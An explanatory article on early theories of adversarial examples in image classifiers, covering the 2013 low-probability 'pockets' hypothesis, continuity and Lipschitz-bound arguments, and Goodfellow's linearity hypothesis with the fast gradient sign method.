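# Low-probability pockets and the linearity hypothesis as early explanations of adversarial examples

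## The 2013 finding that needed explaining

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) gets it wrong, though a person would still label it correctly. In the best-known cases, an attacker shifts the brightness of a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to notice, and a neural network that had recognised the object now puts the picture in an unrelated class, often with high confidence. Researchers call the attacker's change the perturbation.

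The subject took off after 21 December 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed how to reliably fool the strongest image classifiers of the day. Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, lists earlier deliberate attacks, including one on a spam filter by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and one on neural networks by Biggio in 2013. The new attack differed in that its changes were imperceptible and worked on networks for recognising ordinary photographs. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2024) made the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start the study of both attacks and defences.

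Four competing explanations of adversarial examples appeared between 2013 and 2016. Szegedy and colleagues proposed that these errors fill pockets, regions so small that random sampling almost never hits one, yet spread densely through the space of possible images. Goodfellow and two co-authors argued in 2014 that the errors arise because networks respond too linearly to inputs with very many dimensions. A 2015 analysis attributed them to classifiers too inflexible for their task, and a 2016 one to boundaries between classes that tilt until they lie close to the data. All four explanations start from the same measurements, which take a little geometry to interpret.

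### Images as points, classes as regions

A grey-scale image of *h* by *w* pixels is a point in a space with *h* × *w* dimensions, where each coordinate is the brightness of one pixel. All distances below use pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, as in Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Most of the early evidence comes from two image collections, MNIST and ImageNet. MNIST contains handwritten digits in ten classes, and each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so it has 784 coordinates. ImageNet contains colour photographs, which need three values per pixel, so a photograph at the 299 by 299 size that Carlini and Wagner used has 268,203 coordinates.

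A classifier turns such a point into one raw score per class. These raw scores go by the name of logits. A function called softmax then converts the logits *z* into positive numbers that add up to 1, and people read those as probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

The classifier outputs the class with the largest *p*. Because of the exponential, a class whose logit is 3 higher than another's has about 20 times the probability.

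The simplest classifier of this sort, the plain softmax classifier (or softmax regression), computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. A neural network adds layers between the pixels and the logits. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes every sum through a fixed curve. The sigmoid, an older choice, flattens out at 0 and 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, point out that ReLU networks are therefore piecewise linear. Their input space splits into regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, as in the softmax classifier.

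Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. A training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is a list of slopes, one per weight, and then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and optimise over the input, as Mądry and colleagues describe. The gradient with respect to the input has one slope per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Computing this gradient takes no more computation than one step of training.

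The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the classifier's answer switches from one class to another. On it, two classes tie for the highest score. For a plain softmax classifier the boundary between two classes is a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a flat sheet, and Johnson (2019), in slides for a course at the University of Michigan, pictures such a classifier as hyperplanes that carve up a high-dimensional space. The straight-line distance from an image in class *i* to its boundary with class *j* is then

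(*zᵢ* − *zⱼ*) / ‖*wᵢ* − *wⱼ*‖₂

where *wᵢ* and *wⱼ* are the weights of the two classes. A neural network's boundary can bend, so no such formula covers it, but the picture carries over. The size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer is the distance from the image to the nearest stretch of boundary.

Two definitions of distance are in constant use here. The L2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The max norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The two can differ widely for the same perturbation. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.01 gives a max norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of 0.28. Changing one pixel by 0.28 gives the same L2 norm but a max norm 28 times as large.

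Neither norm measures what people notice. Goodfellow's slides show three perturbations that all have an L2 norm of 3.96. One turns the image into a real member of another class, one is random and leaves the class unchanged, and one turns the image into rubbish. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly. The norms are a good stand-in for human perception only when their values are small enough that nobody could dispute the correct label.

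### The search for the smallest perturbation

Szegedy and colleagues took a correctly classified image *x*, picked a wrong label *l*, and asked for the shortest perturbation *r* that would make the network give that label:

minimise ‖*r*‖₂, subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l* and every pixel of *x* + *r* between 0 and 1

Here *f* is the class the network predicts. The condition on the pixels, the "box" in the method's name, keeps the result a valid image. The condition on the label makes the problem hard to solve because the predicted class changes in jumps, which leaves no slope for an optimiser to follow.

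They therefore swapped the condition for a penalty, and minimised

*c*‖*r*‖ + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*)

inside the same box. The loss in this formula measures how far the network is from the *wrong* label that the attacker wants, and it falls smoothly as the image moves towards that label's region. The constant *c* sets the price of distance. When *c* is large, the optimiser hardly moves the image and the label stays correct. When *c* is small, the label changes, but the perturbation may be much longer than it had to be. So the procedure solves the problem again and again with different values of *c*, a line search, and keeps the shortest perturbation that works. The optimiser was L-BFGS, a standard method that uses gradients and builds up a running estimate of the curvature as it goes.

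This attack requires the network's weights and a fair amount of computing for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that the amount of computing made it impractical at the time to train networks on such examples, and introduced a one-step alternative, the fast gradient sign method.

Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, observe that the penalised problem gives the exact answer when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), but that the loss of a deep network generally is not. The distances found in 2013 are therefore upper limits on the smallest possible distance, and the optimiser may have missed a shorter perturbation. Carlini and Wagner later compared seven ways of writing the penalty on MNIST and found a factor of three in quality between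 the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the version that earlier papers had mostly recommended.

### How little it took

To compare classifiers, Szegedy and colleagues reported the distortion, the root mean square change per pixel:

distortion = √( Σ (*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*)² / *n* )

where *x′* is the altered image and *n* the number of pixels. This is the L2 norm divided by √*n*. For MNIST √784 is 28, so a distortion of 0.058 means a perturbation about 1.6 long.

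That was the figure for one of their small MNIST networks, which had two hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units each and ten outputs. It misclassified 1.64% of ordinary test digits. With an average distortion of 0.058, the search reduced its accuracy to 0%. They then tested the same network with Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each pixel with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise caused no errors, although it was larger than the search's distortions, with a typical length of 2.8 against 1.6.

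The difference was the direction. Noise of that kind spreads its length over all 784 dimensions, so it typically moves the image by only about 0.1 along any one direction fixed in advance. The perturbation from the search has its whole length of 1.6 in a single direction, which the optimiser selected because the network's output changes quickly along it.

The same search also found adversarial examples for plain softmax classifiers, at average distortions from 0.062 to 0.14. The attack needed a bigger change when Szegedy and colleagues had penalized large weights more heavily during training, but the most heavily penalized of the three classifiers was also the least accurate. The result matters because these classifiers have no hidden layers. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy complained that people often took adversarial examples for a flaw specific to deep networks, even though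 linear classifiers have the same problem.

The most startling result came from AlexNet, the network that had set off the boom in deep learning for images. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), the journal version of a 2012 paper, describes eight layers of learned weights with 60 million parameters, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. On test photographs, the network's first guess was wrong 37.5% of the time, and its top five guesses missed the right label 17.0% of the time, considerably better than anything before it. Szegedy and colleagues attacked it on 64 images and needed an average distortion of about 0.0065. An ordinary image file stores brightness in 256 steps, so this is a change of less than two steps per value. Nobody could tell the altered images from the originals, even side by side. The sample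 is small, and the average doesn't show how much distortion the hardest image needed, but later attacks on other networks needed even less distortion.

The result conflicted with a new assumption in computer vision. According to Akhtar and Mian, researchers were coming to believe that the Euclidean distance between two pictures' learned features in a deep network approximates how different the pictures look to a person. If so, two pictures that nobody could tell apart should have similar features and get the same label.

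### What an explanation has to cover

Nearly every image has these errors close to it, not just blurred or ambiguous ones. Szegedy and colleagues found them reliably with an imperfect optimiser, and Carlini and Wagner, using better attacks, found them for all 1,000 images they tried from each of three datasets. Their average L2 distance for the easiest wrong label was 1.36 on an MNIST network with 99.5% accuracy. On Inception v3, a much stronger ImageNet network than AlexNet, it was 0.32, a distortion of roughly 0.0006, or a tenth of the AlexNet figure. An explanation that applies only to poor classifiers or unusual inputs therefore can't account for these results.

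Random noise does not cause these errors, even when it is larger than the perturbation that does, yet the errors lie near every image. The rival explanations differ most clearly in how they reconcile these two observations. The errors could lie in rare pockets, or across a single smooth boundary that is close to the image in a few directions and far away in nearly all the others. The 2013 noise experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

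An adversarial example made for one network often fools a second network that has a different architecture or was trained on a different subset of the data. This property, called transfer, makes it hard to attribute the errors to accidents of one training run.

The same network, with the same weights, has 1.64% error on ordinary test images and 0% accuracy under attack. Test error could not have revealed the problem, because the test digits come from the same source as the training digits and nobody had searched near them for the worst case. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy went further, concluding that even classifiers that do very well on the test set are not learning the concepts that determine the correct label.

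## Rare errors spread densely through input space

In the short discussion that ends their 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues offered a "possible explanation" of how a network can do well on new images and still fail on images that look identical to them. They proposed in one sentence that the misclassified images form a set of "extremely low probability", so a test set hardly ever contains one, but that the set is also "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so nearly every test image has one close by. They conceded that they did not understand well how often such errors occur, and left the question to future research.

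The word "pockets" comes from an earlier passage of the paper, about errors that random sampling around an image rarely finds. In that passage, "low probability" refers to the chance of hitting an error by adding noise to a particular image, whereas in the discussion it refers to the chance of meeting an error among ordinary images, such as those in a test set. A set of images can be rare in one sense and common in the other. Photographs covered in static, for example, almost never appear in a test set, but adding noise to an image routinely produces them.

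There is numerical evidence only for the second kind of rarity. Szegedy and colleagues trained three small sigmoid networks, each on half of the MNIST training digits, and these misclassified 2.0% to 2.1% of the test digits. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 per pixel, about the size of the adversarial perturbations, raised the error to 2.2% to 2.6%, and a standard deviation of 0.1 raised it to 2.6% to 2.8%. Noise therefore caused a few extra errors, while the adversarial search found one for every digit.

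They also had a reason to find this especially odd in deep networks. Yoshua Bengio had argued that a deep stack of layers lets a network generalise to inputs far from any training example, such as the same object seen from a different viewpoint, where the pixels may be very different. That argument assumes that the network also behaves well close to its training examples. The 2013 experiments showed a network failing on these nearby inputs even though it handled distant ones.

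### A classifier that is always right and always nearly wrong

A set of numbers is dense among the reals if every interval, however short, contains a member of the set. The rational numbers, which are fractions of whole numbers, are dense because cutting off any number's decimal expansion far enough along gives a fraction as close to the original as you like.

Yet the rationals have a total length of zero, or in mathematical terms, measure zero. They can be put in a list, so we can cover the first with an interval of length *ε*/2, the second with one of length *ε*/4, and the *k*-th with one of length *ε*/2ᵏ. Together the intervals have a total length of at most *ε*, which can be as small as you like, so the total length of the rationals must be zero. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) states that if a smooth curve such as the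 bell curve describes how likely different values are, any set that can be listed in this way has probability zero.

The analogy with the rational numbers depends on errors being both rare and dense, and retellings sometimes lose one of these properties. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes the rationals as a set that is *not* dense, so its version of the analogy no longer implies that there is an error close to every image.

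Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, made the analogy exact by building a classifier for which it is literally true. The classifier's job is to tell positive numbers from negative ones, and it follows this rule:

- answer "positive" for positive irrational numbers and negative rational numbers
- answer "negative" for negative irrational numbers and positive rational numbers

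The classifier labels irrational numbers correctly and rational numbers the wrong way round. If test numbers are drawn at random from the real line, all of them will be irrational with probability 1, so the classifier gets a perfect score. One such number is √2, or 1.4142135623..., which the classifier correctly calls positive. But 1.41421356, which differs from √2 by less than three billionths, is rational, so the classifier calls it negative. The same kind of change, made as small as you like, causes the classifier to mislabel any test number.

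Szegedy and colleagues described the probability as "extremely low", though, not zero, and a pocket ought to have some width. The intervals from the covering proof give an example that fits their description better. If *ε* is 0.001 and the classifier is wrong everywhere inside those intervals, the errors still come arbitrarily close to every number, but a random number between 0 and 1 is misclassified with probability at most 0.001.

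So errors can be rare and still occur everywhere in input space. But as Tanay and Griffin pointed out, the analogy gives no reason why a network would learn such a strange rule. It therefore doesn't explain how training would create the pockets. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, also thought it unlikely that a network's boundary would resemble the arrangement of rationals and irrationals.

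### Continuity rules out the literal version

A stronger objection is that the networks of 2013 could not have implemented such a rule, even if training had pushed them towards it, because their logits are continuous functions of the pixels. A function is continuous if you can make the change in its output as small as you like by keeping the change in its input small enough. Weighted sums, the sigmoid and the ReLU are all continuous, and so is any chain of continuous functions.

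A network gets an image strictly right when the logit of the correct class exceeds the runner-up's by some gap *g* greater than zero. Small changes to the image change the gap only slightly, so there is a ball of positive radius around the image in which the gap changes by less than *g* and the correct class keeps the highest logit. That ball contains no errors, but if errors were dense there, at least one would lie inside it. Errors can therefore be dense everywhere only if the network gets no image strictly right.

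The same reasoning rules out the version with intervals. It also shows that Tanay and Griffin's classifier is unusual in that no continuous score can reproduce it. Such a score would have to be zero or more at every positive irrational and zero or less at every positive rational. Both kinds of number are dense, so a continuous score would be zero at every positive number and could not separate the rationals from the irrationals there.

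Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, call the dense-set idea refuted, and their first lemma gives a simple theoretical argument against it. The lemma concerns an idealised Bayesian network, an average over many networks that each give probability 1 to the correct label of every training image. By continuity, each training image has a ball around it in which the average stays confident of the correct label. The ball may be tiny, so to prove that such a model has no adversarial examples, Gal and Smith also require the model to be uncertain everywhere outside the balls.

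Errors can still become dense in a limit that no actual classifier reaches. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) gives an example on the interval from 0 to 1 with two training points, 0 in the negative class and 1 in the positive class. A sensible classifier switches once, in the middle, as the Bernstein polynomials do at every degree. The Chebyshev polynomials also get both training points right but oscillate in between, and by degree 30 the predicted class switches 29 times. As the degree grows, the misclassified intervals become narrower and more numerous. They are dense in the limit, but at any given degree each has a definite width. The example reproduces the density of errors in the 2013 picture but not their rarity, because the misclassified intervals end up covering about half of the interval from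 0 to 1.

The abstract of the 2013 paper describes networks as "fairly discontinuous to a significant extent", which is best read as meaning that the output can change a great deal over a short distance. The logits are not literally discontinuous, and the predicted label jumps only at the decision boundary, as it does in any classifier with a finite list of classes. By contrast, Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023) argue in *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* that continuity itself is the obstacle to robustness. In many tasks, they argue, the best robust classifier is discontinuous, and a sequence of continuous functions cannot converge uniformly (at every point at once) to a discontinuous one.

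### What is left of the claim

Without "arbitrarily close", the claim is that nearly every image has an error within some small fixed distance. That is true, but it only restates the search results. It doesn't explain how the errors got there or what shape they have, and it could hold without pockets.

A flat boundary would have produced the same noise results. Suppose the boundary nearest to an MNIST digit is a flat sheet 1.6 away, the typical length of the search's perturbations. Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel typically moves the image only about 0.1 towards or away from the sheet. Crossing it would take a move of 16 standard deviations, which has a probability far below one in 10⁵⁰. Nobody would find an error by random sampling, even though every point beyond the sheet is one.

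Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a general form of this in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. If the boundary near a point is flat, the chance that random noise of a given length crosses it shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. They also tested real networks, including ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier, where an attack succeeded on 94.2% of the images. They tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images, up to ten times as long as the smallest successful attack, and only 2.5% of the images were misclassified under any of them.

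We can therefore explain adversarial examples without the exotic set in the analogy, but pockets may still exist. Finding out requires examining the shape of the error regions directly, as later experiments did by tracking the network's output along lines through input space.

### How far eight layers can stretch a change

The nearest thing to a mechanism in the 2013 paper is a separate calculation of how much a network can magnify a small change to its input. For each layer *k*, Szegedy and colleagues looked for a number *Lₖ* such that

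‖*φₖ*(*x*) − *φₖ*(*x* + *r*)‖ ≤ *Lₖ* ‖*r*‖ for every input *x* and every change *r*

where *φₖ* is the function that the layer computes and both lengths are Euclidean. The smallest such number is the layer's Lipschitz constant, and it is a cap on the layer's steepness. If one layer can at most double a change and the next can at most triple it, the two together can at most multiply it by six. An upper limit for the whole network is therefore the product of the limits for its layers.

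A ReLU layer can increase the distance between two inputs by at most a factor equal to the largest singular value of its weight matrix. The added constants cancel when you subtract one result from the other, and setting negatives to zero afterwards never moves two numbers further apart. Convolutional layers, which slide the same small set of weights across the image, also amount to a matrix, though a huge one. For these, "Intriguing properties of neural networks" uses a Fourier transform, which reduces the problem to finding the largest stretch at any single spatial frequency. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood, cannot increase a distance.

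These are the limits they computed for AlexNet, with the running product added:

| AlexNet layer | Upper limit on stretch | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolutional 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolutional 3 | 7 | 193 |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolutional 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

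By this calculation, a change of length 1 in the input could move the logits by up to about 790,000. The list omits AlexNet's normalisation layers, which rescale the outputs of other layers and have a limit of their own. Every entry is above 1, so Szegedy and colleagues concluded that instability can begin as early as the first layer.

This number is an upper bound, and probably a very loose one. To reach it, a perturbation would have to point in the direction that the first layer stretches most, come out pointing in the direction that the second layer stretches most, and so on through all eight layers, without any ReLU setting part of it to zero. The calculation does not show that such a perturbation exists.

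A limit on how far the logits can move is also not a limit on label changes, because steepness matters only relative to the gap between the top two logits. If all 1,000 logits rise together by a large amount, the predicted class stays the same. Multiplying every weight and constant in the last layer by ten raises the limit tenfold, but the ranking of the classes stays the same for every image, so the boundary does not move.

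That comparison gives a guaranteed radius for the error-free ball. The gap between two logits can change by at most √2 times the distance that the logits move, and the logits move at most *L* times as far as the input. If the gap is *g*, no perturbation shorter than *g*/(√2 × *L*) can change the answer. With *L* at 790,000 and a generous gap of 10, which makes the correct class about 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up, the guaranteed radius is about 0.000009. One brightness step in an ordinary image file is about 0.004, so the guarantee covers no image except the original, which makes it useless in practice.

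The calculation also doesn't show where the errors are, because each limit is a single number that holds for every input. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that large limits do not imply that adversarial examples exist, though small ones would rule them out. They also noted that the results do not explain why the same examples fool different networks. They suggested penalising the limits during training, an idea that others later developed into a defence.

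The calculation, which is the 2013 paper's only quantitative account of instability, also seems to have little to do with pockets. It measures how strongly weight matrices stretch their inputs, and a matrix acts the same way everywhere in its input space. A large value is as compatible with a steep linear function as with a surface full of pockets, so the calculation fits the later linearity hypothesis equally well.

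### Did the 2013 paper blame nonlinearity?

Later accounts often link the pocket explanation to nonlinearity. Tanay and Griffin wrote that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, without going into detail, that the high nonlinearity of deep networks made the pockets possible. Barati and colleagues, drawing on Tanay and Griffin, repeated in 2021 that the pocket view treats the errors as a side effect of nonlinearity. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* opens by rejecting "speculative explanations" based on extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with too little model averaging and regularisation, but does not attribute them to anyone.

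Szegedy and colleagues' own account is vaguer. They call a network's output a "highly nonlinear function of its input", but only as general background, just before they bring up Bengio's argument about distant generalisation. In the abstract, they say that networks succeed because they can represent so many functions, and that this expressiveness also leads them to learn solutions with counter-intuitive properties. They give no argument connecting either remark to the pockets.

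Still, the later reading is a reasonable inference, because pockets require a nonlinear classifier. A linear softmax classifier with ten classes divides the input space into at most ten regions. Each region is an intersection of half-spaces and is therefore convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. Ten convex regions can't form many small, separate pockets around every digit.

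The softmax results in the same 2013 paper are hard to reconcile with the pocket explanation. The search fooled all three of these linear classifiers, and the one with the lightest weight penalty needed about as little distortion as the sigmoid networks with hidden layers. If pockets were the cause, linear classifiers should have been much harder to fool, because they cannot have pockets. A defender of the explanation could reply that linear classifiers have a different problem that only looks similar. Tanay and Griffin later argued, in defense of another theory, that the errors of linear classifiers on MNIST differ in kind from those of deep networks on photographs. Szegedy and colleagues listed the softmax figures alongside the others and did not comment on the conflict.

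Christian Szegedy, the 2013 paper's first author, and his co-author Ian Goodfellow soon changed their minds. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which they co-wrote a year later, states in its summary that space is not full of pockets that tile it like the rational numbers. It argues instead that networks are too linear, and cites the vulnerability of softmax classifiers as evidence.

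## Too much linear behaviour in many dimensions

In December 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks respond too linearly to inputs with many dimensions, a claim now called the linearity hypothesis. Their argument begins with a single weighted sum, which cannot contain pockets.

### Many small changes to one sum

Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. If the classes are well separated, a sensible classifier should therefore assign the same class to two images that differ by less than this in every pixel. That condition limits each pixel separately, so Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy measured perturbations by the max norm.

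Suppose a linear classifier gives an image *x* the score *w*·*x* + *b*, the sum of the pixels times their weights plus a constant. A perturbation *η* shifts the score by

*w*·*η* = Σᵢ *wᵢηᵢ*

If no pixel may change by more than *ε*, the most that pixel *i* can add to this sum is *ε*|*wᵢ*|. It does so when the attacker brightens it by *ε* where the weight is positive and darkens it by *ε* where the weight is negative. The pixels don't interfere with one another, so the attacker can do this for all of them at once. The best perturbation is *η* = *ε* sign(*w*), and the shift is

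*ε* Σᵢ |*wᵢ*| = *εmn*

where *n* is the number of weights and *m* is their average size, ignoring signs.

Suppose a linear model has weights that are all 0.1 in size and takes a 784-pixel MNIST image as input. Changing each pixel by *ε* = 0.1 in the direction that raises the score adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per pixel, or 7.84 in total. If a coin toss decides each pixel's direction instead, about half of the contributions are negative and most of the total cancels. The standard deviation of the sum is then 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. Even half of the worst-case shift would be 14 standard deviations out, so random noise would almost never reach it.

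The ratio of 7.84 to 0.28 is 28, the square root of 784. In general, the aligned changes add up to *εmn* and the random ones to about *εm*√*n*, so the aligned total is √*n* times as large. This ratio is exact when all weights have the same size and somewhat smaller when they differ. For weights that follow a bell curve centred on zero, it is about 0.8 × √*n*, or 22 here.

The standard two-class formula for converting a score *s* into a probability is 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)), so a score of 3 gives the correct class a probability of 95%. The aligned perturbation reduces the score to −4.84 and the probability to 0.8%, whereas a typical random one leaves the probability between 94% and 96%. Both perturbations have a max norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8. The 2013 noise experiment showed the same contrast between random and well-aimed changes.

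Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy likened the effect to "accidental steganography", steganography being the hiding of one message inside another. A linear model responds only to the part of its input that lines up with its weights, even when the image contains other, much stronger signals. The pattern *ε* sign(*w*) is faint to the eye, but it lines up with the weights better than any other pattern of its size.

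As the number of pixels increases, the shift grows in proportion while the max norm of the perturbation stays the same. For a colour photograph with 268,203 values, the same weights and the same *ε* would give a shift of 2,682, and the advantage over random changes would be about 518-fold. This assumes that the weights don't shrink as pixels are added. A large shift changes the label only if it exceeds the gap between the scores, and Tanay and Griffin later objected that this gap can grow with the dimension too.

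### From one sum to a deep network

The linear argument applies directly to a softmax classifier, because the difference between two classes' logits is a weighted sum of the pixels. This gives the linearity hypothesis an advantage over pockets, since it explains the vulnerability found in linear classifiers in 2013. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that it also applies to deep networks because of how engineers design them.

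Training sends the gradient backwards through the layers, multiplying it by the slope of each unit. A sigmoid is almost flat when its output is near 0 or 1, so very little of the gradient gets through and the layers below learn slowly. Engineers therefore prefer units that are close to linear. A ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 whenever its input is positive. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, and is linear while the same sum stays largest. An LSTM, a unit for sequences such as text, carries its memory from step to step mainly by addition. Even in sigmoid networks, careful tuning keeps the units mostly in the middle of the curve, where it is nearly straight. Goodfellow and his co-authors concluded that "Models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb."

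Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write out the linear function that a ReLU network computes within each region of its input space. Remove the units that output zero for a given image, then multiply the layers' remaining weight matrices together. The result is a single matrix *V* and a list of constants *a*, such that

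logits(*z*) = *Vz* + *a*

for every input *z* that switches on the same units as the original image. Within that region, the dot-product argument holds exactly. The weights *w* are the difference between two rows of *V*, one for the correct class and one for a wrong class.

Outside the region, the argument is no longer exact. A perturbation of size *ε* may switch many units on or off, and each switch changes *V*. A ReLU network with enough units can approximate a very curved function by joining many short, flat pieces, so being piecewise linear does not make a network nearly linear over the distance that an attack covers. The hypothesis needs the stronger claim that neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy hypothesised that networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation", and tested this by building an attack that would work only if something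 like it were true.

### The fast gradient sign method

Let *J*(*x*, *y*) be the network's loss on an image *x* with correct label *y*, and let *g* be the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. If the loss is close to linear near *x*, then

*J*(*x* + *η*, *y*) ≈ *J*(*x*, *y*) + *g*·*η*

The last term is a weighted sum like the one above, with the gradient in place of the weights. The same reasoning gives the best perturbation with a max norm of *ε*:

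*η* = *ε* sign(*g*)

In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry *gᵢ*, and moves every pixel by *ε* in the direction that raises the loss. The predicted rise is *ε* Σᵢ |*gᵢ*|. Only the signs matter because the max norm limits each pixel's change separately. Under the L2 norm, the pixels would share a single limit, and the best step would be proportional to the gradient.

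Unlike the 2013 search, the method needs only one gradient per image. The attacker fixes *ε* in advance and checks whether the label changes, rather than searching for the smallest perturbation that works. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) note in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that a larger *ε* makes success more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to see. The formula also lets pixels leave the valid range from 0 to 1, so their software has an option to clip them back.

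The method is exact for logistic regression, the two-class linear classifier. The loss on an image with label *y* (+1 or −1) is log(1 + exp(−*y*(*w*·*x* + *b*))). Its gradient with respect to the image is a positive number times −*yw*, so the sign of the gradient is −*y* sign(*w*), which is the worst perturbation from the dot-product argument. The attack changes the prediction for a correctly classified image when its score, *w*·*x* + *b*, is less than *ε* Σ|*wᵢ*| from zero. With ten classes, the gradient is a combination of the classes' weight vectors whose proportions change as the image moves, so even for a softmax classifier the step is only approximately the best one.

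Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy reported these results:

| Classifier | Images | *ε* | Error under attack | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

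On unaltered digits, the logistic regression model misclassified only 1.6% of the 3s and 7s, and a maxout network of this kind misclassified about 0.94% of digits across all ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Preprocessing left its pixels with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an *ε* of 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation.

Logistic regression is the clearest case, since the same pattern fools the model on nearly every 3, and the reverse pattern on nearly every 7. A person looking at the pattern would not see any connection to the difference between the two digits. Goodfellow and his co-authors also found that rotating an image by a small angle towards the gradient reliably fooled networks, so the effect does not depend on moving every pixel by the same amount.

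The best-known demonstration uses GoogLeNet, a deep network that Szegedy and others at Google had built for ImageNet. The network labelled a photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence, and after one step with an *ε* of 0.007, a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the perturbation alone a nematode with 8.2% confidence. Goodfellow later explained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article for a general audience, that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the image used for publication and existed only in the more precise numbers that the network received. GoogLeNet takes about 150,000 values per photograph, so if the linearity hypothesis is right, a random pattern of ±0.007 would shift its scores up to about 390 times less than the adversarial one. The demonstration covers a single picture, however, and the 2014 paper gives no success rate for ImageNet.

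### How large is an *ε* of 0.25?

The MNIST attacks are much larger than the 2013 ones. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives a clearly visible perturbation with an L2 norm of 7, compared with about 1.6 for the 2013 search on a small sigmoid network. Such changes may not count as slight, and the precision argument, which concerned differences below 1/255, may not cover them.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy answered that MNIST pixels are essentially binary, either "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier ought to cope with perturbations within a range 0.5 wide, and people can easily read the altered digits. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gave a fuller justification. Researchers want to know how a classifier does on unlabelled images, and they can test this without new labelling by copying the label from a labelled image nearby. Perturbations should therefore be as large as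 possible while the true label is certain to stay the same.

He used distances between digits to show that the max norm suits this purpose better than the L2 norm. He left out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. Among the remaining digits, the closest pair from different classes in L2 norm is a 4 and a 9, 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel has an L2 norm of 4.8 but leaves a 4 looking like a 4. An L2 limit large enough to allow that noise would therefore also let an attacker turn a 4 into a real 9. In max norm, the closest pair from different classes is 0.76 apart, well above 0.3, because turning one digit into another requires drawing or erasing strokes.

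The 0.25 attacks therefore cause real mistakes, but the changes they make to the images are visible. The paper's evidence that tiny changes can also cause mistakes is the GoogLeNet picture and the earlier searches.

### A classifier that does not extrapolate

If linear behaviour causes the errors, a classifier that responds in a different way should resist them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested a shallow radial basis function network, or RBF network, which compares an image with a stored template for each class. In its simplest form, the confidence that the image belongs to a class is

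*p* = exp(−*β*‖*x* − *μ*‖²)

where *μ* is the template and *β* sets how quickly confidence falls with distance. A linear score keeps growing for as long as the input moves in the direction of the weights. The RBF score peaks at the template and fades to zero in every direction.

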